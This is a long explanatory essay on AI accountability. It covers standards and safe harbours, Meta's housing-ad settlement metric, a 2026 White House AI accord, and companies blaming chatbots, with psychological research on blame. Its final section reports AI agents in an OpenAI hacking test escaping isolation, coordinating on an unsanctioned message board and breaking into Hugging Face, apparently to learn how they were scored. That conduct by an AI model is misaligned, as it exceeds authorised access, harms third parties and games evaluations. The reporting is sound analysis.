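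A harder problem is that some of the questions in setting standards are political. Someone writing a standard on bias may have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. The dispute between Northpointe and its critics showed that reasonable people can disagree about which figure matters. Companies can pay staff to attend committee meetings for years, which rejected job applicants can't do. For a long time, outsiders had to buy many standards to read them. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public was entitled to see several standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law.

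The standards are also late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, well before the rules for hiring software were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for hiring software. The proposal made the start of a legal duty depend on the pace of technical committees. Companies do need time to build to a standard once it is available, but a company can compare its screener's scores by age without waiting for a standard.

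### State defences for following a framework

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it followed a specified procedure or standard. Ohio adopted a similar defence for data breaches in 2018. A company sued there for careless security can defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework.

Texas applied the idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bans a few uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The company has a defence if it discovered the violation itself, for example by testing the system with hostile inputs. It also has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National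 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

Under NIST's framework, a company should identify its risks, measure them, decide how to manage them and make someone responsible. The framework doesn't specify how much risk to accept. Two vendors could both follow it and find an impact ratio of 0.7, and one might withdraw its screener while the other kept selling it. A court that asked only whether the vendors had followed the framework would treat them alike.

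The best argument for the Texas defence is that it rewards firms for finding their own violations. Google's safety research counted against it in *Garcia*, but a company that will escape a penalty for violations it finds has less reason to avoid looking for them. The defence also applies only to suits under the Texas AI law, so a rejected applicant can still sue the employer under federal law.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it carried out the assessments and disclosures the law required. It also gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or a similar one. In 2025, legislators postponed the date the law would take effect.

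### A target for Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over how it delivered housing advertisements. If a landlord asked Facebook to show an advertisement to everyone in a city, Meta's software predicted who would find it relevant and showed it mostly to them. The government alleged that these predictions relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, which would breach the Fair Housing Act.

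Meta settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, gave up one targeting tool for housing advertisements, and agreed to build software that would make the people who saw an advertisement more like those eligible to see it. The penalty was then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, but it was a trivial sum for Meta.

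The two sides then had to agree on what "more like" meant. Their measure, which they call variance, compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible share, E, is its share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the eligible users over the previous 30 days. Its delivery share, D, is its share of the showings of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring minus signs:

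Variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|

Suppose the shares for one advertisement are:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Delivery share | 62% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of the showings from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible shares.

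Meta had to achieve a low variance for only a share of its advertisements. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the shares that had to come within 10% and within 5%. These shares rose in three stages during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table gives the targets for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

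| Share of advertisements with | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in that period, though its margin was narrower at first. Guidehouse reported that in late 2023, in a wider group that included smaller advertisements, 81.3% were within 10% for race, against a target of 80.1%. By mid-2024 the figure was 83.8%.

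### Did the target help anyone find a home?

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, though the government had to consent. Guidehouse received totals for each advertisement but not the underlying records of who saw what. It had to invent a data set to examine how Meta calculated its results. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta calculated the results correctly from those totals, but not that the totals were right.

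Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, tested the software without help from Meta. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf and hair care, and told Meta that one of each pair was for housing, so that the new software would apply to it. In 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% every time without the software. With it, the variance was always below 10%, and below 5% in 15 cases, so the software did what the settlement required.

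But on average, advertisements under the new software reached 9.8% fewer people, and each person cost the advertiser 12% more to reach. A company can equalise access to housing advertisements partly by showing them to fewer people. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an advertiser's budget among the groups instead, which reached more people from every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. The lost reach therefore resulted from how Meta chose to meet the target.

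The researchers also found gaps in the target. It counts showings, not people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every advertisement equally, whether a thousand people see it or a million. Meta could have met the 81% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of advertisements. In a sample of political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of showings. The researchers did not show that Meta had exploited either gap, but Guidehouse's checks were not designed to detect this.

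Meta voluntarily extended the software to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't cover, but it applied the same kind of system much more weakly there, where it had no target to meet. When Imana and colleagues labelled a hair-care advertisement as housing, about 43–44% of its showings went to Black users. When they labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, the figure was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% it got without the software. These figures come from one advertisement, run on three audiences for each label, so they may not hold exactly elsewhere. Still, the company and the technology were the same, and the main known difference was the legal obligation.

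That obligation was enforceable because the settlement was also a court judgment. Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and a judge could settle disputes over what that included, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. If Meta missed a target, the government could go back to the judge. The settlement ran until 27 June 2026.

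### The White House accord

The leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord calls for four layers of control:

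- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it gains access to other people's computer systems;
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

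The accord had no dates until December. The companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

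The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

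An outside auditor is still better than an internal team, because it has a professional reputation that the company can't take away by ending its contract. Clients also pay financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting rules that the clients didn't write and can face penalties for careless audits. The accord leaves the AI companies to develop the safety standards in meetings with one another. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company's controls meet the company's own standards when no one has decided whether those standards are good enough.

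A state could still sue one of the companies for deception if the company told customers that an auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had not. New Mexico successfully sued Meta for deception.

### What makes a test bind the company

| | Who sets the measure | Who sees the data | What failure costs | Does passing end the inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City audit | The city, but employers decide whether it applies | An auditor the employer hires; the public sees summary ratios | Nothing for a bad ratio; up to $1,500 a day for not posting | No, discrimination law still applies |
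| EU standards | Standards bodies, with the Commission's approval | The maker, and regulators who ask | A fine or an order to withdraw the system, if it breaches the Act | Only until a regulator rebuts the presumption |
| Texas defence | NIST or another framework's publisher; the company decides how much risk to accept | The company, and the attorney general in an investigation | Loss of the defence | It can, in suits under the Texas AI law |
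| Meta settlement | Meta and the government together | Guidehouse and the government, as totals | A return to court | For this case, while the settlement ran |
| White House accord | The companies | Auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty | No legal inquiry depends on it |

A precise measure and an independent auditor are not enough to hold a company accountable. New York's law has both but has probably changed little, because employers can decide they are exempt and face no penalty for a bad result. Meta's settlement had a flawed measure and a reviewer who depended on Meta's totals, yet the software measurably changed who saw housing advertisements. Meta couldn't declare itself exempt, it had negotiated the targets with the party that had sued it, and a judge could enforce them.

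By these criteria, the White House accord is currently the weakest of the five. The companies write the standards, choose the auditors and face no legal penalty if they fail. The accord is also the newest, and Congress could turn its four layers into law. It would then have to decide who sets the minimum standards and what happens to a company that doesn't meet them.

Edelman's warning applies most directly to Texas and the EU, whose laws give companies a legal advantage for following a procedure or standard. EU regulators can still look beyond a company's documents, but it is uncertain whether they will. An agency with few engineers and thousands of systems to supervise will be tempted to leave alone any company that says it meets the standard.

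### The case for standards

Without a measurable rule, the law often relies on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". These let a court deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but they are hard to enforce. A regulator has to hire experts to argue each case, and a company may learn what it should have done only after it has lost. Babcock made this complaint about juries and fuel tanks. It matters more for a small software firm than for General Motors, because the small firm can't absorb the loss if it guesses wrong.

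Edelman's own account partly supports this argument. Employers could define compliance for themselves because the Civil Rights Act was so vague, and a clear standard from someone else would have left them less to define. The Fair Housing Act is also broad, and before 2023 nobody could have said how far an advertisement's audience was allowed to differ from its eligible audience. The settlement set a numerical limit that Guidehouse could check three times a year.

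Passing a test becomes a problem when it protects a firm from claims about harms the test doesn't measure. American car law has largely avoided this since 1966, because a carmaker that meets federal safety standards can still be sued over a dangerous design. Under the same approach, a hiring tool's audit for sex and race bias would count in cases about those biases but wouldn't affect an older applicant's age discrimination claim. But few companies have published audits in New York, which suggests that companies will avoid publishing tests if they get nothing in return.

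California's employment regulations offer a compromise in which testing can help an employer's defence but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. Since October 2025, they have allowed courts to consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they showed and what the employer did about the results. An employer that had tested the résumé screener only for sex bias could get some credit for that, but an older applicant's lawyer could ask why it had never tested for age bias.

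## Does blaming the machine reduce blame on the company?

An employer that never tested its hiring software can blame the software for rejecting an applicant, and the vendor can say it only sells software. Other companies have blamed a chatbot, an employee or their users. Experiments suggest that people are often less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. The few courts and tribunals that have ruled on such excuses have been less lenient than the people in those experiments.

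### Air Canada's chatbot

After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but the airline refused the discount.

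In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, without explaining why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his, though Air Canada is famous for having argued it. An employee represented the airline, so the argument may have been careless rather than a considered legal strategy.

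Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The technical cause of the wrong answer didn't matter to Rivers's decision, because he framed the answer as a careless statement by a business to its customer. The decision doesn't bind any court, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that put a chatbot on their website.

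### Workday, "a software vendor"

Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and was rejected for all of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. He alleged that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to be reading applications.

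Workday replied that the discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency but let the main claims proceed. The laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and a company can't escape them by handing its hiring to someone else. If Workday's software rejected applicants, as Mobley alleged, Workday was doing part of the employers' job. Like the decision in *Garcia*, this ruling was preliminary, and Lin did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

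In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and in June 2026 she allowed claims under California law too. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under that law unless the employer was, but according to lawyers at Duane Morris, she held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports that she dismissed a claim that the software disadvantaged Asian American applicants.

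Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Workday still calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company now uses this argument to oppose a group lawsuit. Each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to set them, so Workday says a court would have to decide job by job whether it had acted as the employer's agent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and few could afford to sue alone.

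Workday also has a good argument about evidence. Applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not, so a rejection alone doesn't show that the software caused it. But applicants can't see which features an employer used, and Bot Mutiny reports that the data they obtained from the other side doesn't include anyone's age. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

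### Four explanations for Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on Musk's social network, X. After four public failures in 2025 and 2026, xAI or its staff gave four different explanations.

| | What Grok did | What xAI, its staff or Musk blamed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | A former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" |
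| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions | "An unauthorized modification" to its instructions |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler | "An update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", and, in Musk's words, a Grok "too compliant to user prompts" |
| January 2026 | Made sexualised images of real women and of children | Users, who Musk said would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" |

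Some of these explanations contained useful technical detail. In July, xAI traced the fault to old instructions that had been active for 16 hours, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Someone at xAI had written that instruction, but the company didn't explain who had approved it or why the review process it had promised in May hadn't caught it. It made its statements on X, where nobody could require it to answer these questions.

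The promises xAI made in May had some effect. The company began publishing Grok's instructions, so in July outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

In January 2026, authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations into the companies' own conduct, despite efforts to blame users. Within about two weeks of Musk's warning to users, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The users who asked for the images were at fault too, but if the company could block such requests that quickly, it could have done so before releasing the feature.

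### What other organisations say

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made demands of an organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. They sorted the organisations' replies into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday called itself a vendor |
| Denying or playing down the harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, at first didn't tell California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
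| Restricting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a face recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to a New York firm |
| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called the system that graded students in 2020 "robust" |
| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret |
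| Conceding a little, or slowly | Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued over cuts to their home care but resisted changing the algorithm |

Organisations can deny responsibility by blaming the machine, but they also defend the machine by blaming people. When a false face recognition match led Detroit police to accuse a woman who was eight months pregnant, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". Pi and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are sometimes right. An officer who arrests someone based only on a computer match has investigated badly.

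To find cases, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, for words such as "lawsuit", "protest" and "allege". They added cases from two earlier studies and from the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new from them.

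This method can show what kinds of reply exist, but not how common they are. A company that apologised and paid at once would rarely appear, because there would be no dispute to report. The sample therefore probably makes organisations look more stubborn than they are. It also leaves out people who never learned that an algorithm had harmed them, which has the opposite effect.

Five factors affected how the disputes turned out:

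- whether people could trace a concrete harm to somebody's decision;
- whether those affected formed a coalition and attracted attention;
- what it would cost the organisation to change, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a decision against it;
- how the challengers defined the problem.

The Idaho case illustrates the last two. When the state refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care it had cut switched from a technical argument about how the formula worked to a legal one, that the state had given them no fair chance to challenge the cuts. They could show this without seeing the formula. The legal argument won them a 2017 settlement that required Idaho to replace the formula, but the state had still not fully done so by 2026.

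### How often does anyone pay?

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues) examines what followed 1,060 incidents recorded before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public repository. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of them, and victims received compensation in 6%.

| What happened after the incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The party responsible made a statement | 51% |
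| Someone investigated | 34% |
| Someone began legal action | 17% |
| Someone faced a penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 11% |
| The AI system's design changed | 11% |
| Victims received compensation | 6% |
| The product or feature was permanently withdrawn | 4% |

The 51% counts any "statement", including apologies, justifications and flat denials, so it doesn't measure how many organisations accepted blame. The 6% is also hard to interpret, because news reports miss private settlements, some lawsuits were unfinished, and in some incidents nobody had lost anything that money could replace. A language model did most of the classifying and agreed with human coders about what had happened 87% of the time. That agreement is high enough to support the gap between 51% and 6%, but not small differences between the rarer outcomes.

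*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses to only 48 of the 962 incidents it examined in the AI Incident Database, or 5%. This is far fewer than Xiao and colleagues found, mainly because they counted any public statement in the news coverage, whereas the database counts only official acknowledgements that its editors have tagged, which they began doing in 2023.

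Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown makers led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. This seems to conflict with Pi and colleagues' finding that people do better when they can trace a harm to someone's decision, but that study covered only harms that people had fought over. Knowing who was responsible probably helps people who complain, without making the company respond when nobody does.

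### What companies tell their investors

Companies have more reason to be candid in the reports they file with the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because they can be liable for misleading investors. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) found that the share of public companies listing AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, though many did so in general terms.

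Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked such filings against 1,901 incidents. They sorted both into 24 types of risk and asked whether the company had disclosed the relevant type before the incident or in its next report. For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. This test is lenient, since a vague sentence about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure.

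Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The most likely reason is that the law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor. A car that crashes leads to recalls and lawsuits, but it is hard to sue over a less informed public. A company can therefore comply with the law and still not disclose most of the harm it does to people who aren't its customers or shareholders.

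Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely admit that a risk has already become a harm, and they reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. The study leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC. One of them, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

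### Are people less angry at an algorithm?

The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested this in eight studies, published in 2023 as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about a company whose hiring process discriminated against women, and learned that either an algorithm or a person had made the decisions. Those who read about the algorithm were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible. The pattern appeared in online samples, a sample chosen to resemble the wider population, and a sample of technology workers.

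Participants were more forgiving because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found a similar effect for brands in eight experiments, reported in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021). Consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when a harmful error was made by an algorithm rather than a person. This difference shrank or disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human, for example because it had a human name or could learn. On this evidence, a company that gives its chatbot a name and a personality may face a more negative reaction when the chatbot makes a harmful error.

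In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (December 2024), the psychologist Minjoo Joo gave some participants human details about an AI system that had done something wrong, such as its name, age, height and hobby. These participants blamed the AI more than the others did. They also gave the company a smaller share of the blame when asked to divide it among everyone involved, but when they rated each party separately, they blamed the company as much as the other participants did.

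The two results are compatible. Suppose someone rates the company's blame at 8 out of 10 and the AI's at 2, giving the company 80% of the total. If the human details raise the AI's rating to 6, the company's share falls to 57% even though its own rating is still 8. Asking people to divide blame can therefore make it look as if blame has shifted from the company to the AI when only the AI's blame has increased. The evidence cited earlier that people blame others less once they have found one culprit should be checked for the same problem.

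Research on cars is less favorable to companies. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2025), Ryan McManus and colleagues compared harms caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by self-driving cars and robot soldiers. The less the human had to do with the harm, the more people blamed the manufacturer and its executives. This held whether participants rated each party separately or divided the blame among them.

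Bigman's and McManus's results seem to conflict because they compare the machine with different people. In the hiring studies, the algorithm replaces an employee whose bigotry would have reflected on the company. In the driving studies, the automation replaces a customer who would otherwise have taken the blame. So a company may be blamed less when it automates its own staff's decisions, but more when it automates its customers'.

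All these experiments used short written stories, and participants usually answered straight away. They heard no rebuttal from a victim's lawyer and saw no leaked emails. A useful experiment would show people a real explanation, such as xAI's statement about the code path, and then tell half of them who had approved the instructions.

### The nearest human

When a machine and its operator are both at fault, the operator tends to get more of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. If only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. If both did, people blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient on faulty automation. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), by contrast, found that people blamed automation and its makers more than they blamed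 a human for an equivalent crash.

Madeleine Elish had already described the risk to operators in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline's training and the designers of the automation had helped put them in that position.

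The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 fits the idea fairly well. An Uber test car hit Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian who would cross its path. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

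Vasquez had some control over the car and neglected a duty, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But watching a car that almost drives itself attentively for hours is hard, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing it.

Two sets of experiments suggest that the public makes little allowance for how hard it can be for a person to take over from a machine. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even when they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to react. Mads Arnestad and colleagues (2024) found that people blamed a human more if the machine had a manual mode, even if there was no time to use it. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by adding a manual mode that people have no time to use.

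Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a similar dispute in health insurance. Families of patients who died after UnitedHealth stopped paying for their care are suing the company, alleging that it relied on an algorithm, nH Predict, that it knew had a 90% error rate. That figure probably overstates the overall error rate, because it comes from denials that patients appealed, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth replies that the tool was only a guide and that people made every decision. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, which would leave reviewers little freedom to decide.

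Customers can end up in the same position. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," which they argue make users responsible for errors that companies can't prevent. A warning is still better than none, and a lawyer who cites an invented case in court deserves some blame. But the tribunal didn't excuse Air Canada on the grounds that its customer should have checked the chatbot's answer.

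### Moral outsourcing

In 2018 the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" for blaming technology for decisions that people make. In moral outsourcing, unlike in a moral crumple zone, people blame the machine. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, Chowdhury objects to statements such as "AI did X" because they make harm seem inevitable. If we say someone built a faulty product, we can ask that person to fix it.

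In December 2020, Stanford's hospital allotted only seven of its first 5,000 Covid vaccines to the junior doctors who were treating patients. A hospital leader told protesting staff that the algorithm hadn't worked right. The algorithm was a short set of rules that gave people points for things like age and job. People at Stanford had chosen the rules, and they could have seen whom the rules left out before vaccinations began. The excuse failed, and Stanford changed its plan. Its own doctors were protesting in the lobby with journalists watching, which gave them more leverage than most people have.

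Journalists can shift responsibility from a company to its chatbot by treating the chatbot's output as an apology. In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for making a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for one, and it wrote a defiant refusal to apologise when another user asked for that. Neither text committed xAI to anything, and reporters who asked the company for comment received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

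Calling AI agents "rogue" raises the same concern. But not every sentence with a machine as its subject is an evasion. "The steering shaft moved back into the driver's head" helped Erling Larsen sue General Motors, because the next question was who had designed the shaft.

### Can blaming the machine be useful?

Killoran and Park think that critics are too quick to dismiss blame of this kind as scapegoating. They agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, because it has no moral understanding and can't make amends. But they argue that people's complaints about it contain information about what went wrong, and they distinguish three kinds:

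- **Ignorance.** "I don't know how it works" suggests that the company has explained too little.
- **Diminished control.** "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the company has taken too much authority away from people.
- **Condemnation.** "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system has crossed a moral line, and that a technical repair may not be enough.

A regulator could use complaints about a machine to decide what to investigate first. If hundreds of patients complain that they couldn't get a person to reconsider a decision, the regulator should ask what powers the insurer's reviewers had, as well as how accurate the algorithm was. These complaints could then lead the regulator to frame the harm as an institutional problem.

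The article is an opinion piece and offers no experimental evidence that the method works. People's complaints depend on what they have read and what they can see from outside. For example, a patient may say "I don't know how it works" about an algorithm that an insurer has explained well but that denies too much care. Researchers could test the method by sorting complaints about past failures and checking whether they predicted what investigators later found. Until then, complaints are a reason to investigate but weak evidence of the cause.

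### Less anger is not less liability

Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to consider the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. This shows the intuitions of potential jurors, not what the law requires. Participants were more lenient because they saw no prejudice in the algorithm. Some claims under American employment law require intent to discriminate, but disparate-impact claims rest on unequal results, like those the 80% guideline measures.

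In Mobley's lawsuit, Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims. In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but Lin rejected that argument, HR Dive reports. She then refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The absence of a bigot, which made Bigman's participants less outraged, therefore ended only the claim of intentional discrimination.

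Public anger still affects whether anyone enforces the law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. Private lawsuits can continue, but an applicant who can't afford one has lost a possible source of help. If voters mind biased software less than biased managers, politicians will be under less pressure to reverse the order.

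Some states no longer let companies use the machine as a legal excuse. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

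Juries can also blame a person more than a company and still make the company pay. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla said he alone was at fault. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, $200 million of it as punishment.

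## Who answers when an AI agent does harm nobody ordered?

The Miami jury could divide the blame for Naibel Benavides's death between Tesla and a driver. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Nobody can sue an agent, so the dispute is over whether OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did.

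### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of AI agents' hacking skills. The test was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it failed to do either. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications.

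METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

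Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined in anyway, while others refused.

The agents' motive matters much less to a court than to engineers, since neither motive was OpenAI's. Engineers care about it because hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

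### OpenAI's explanations

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on the test and had escaped a "highly isolated environment". It said it had deliberately switched off the safeguards it puts on customers' models so it could measure how well the tested models could hack.

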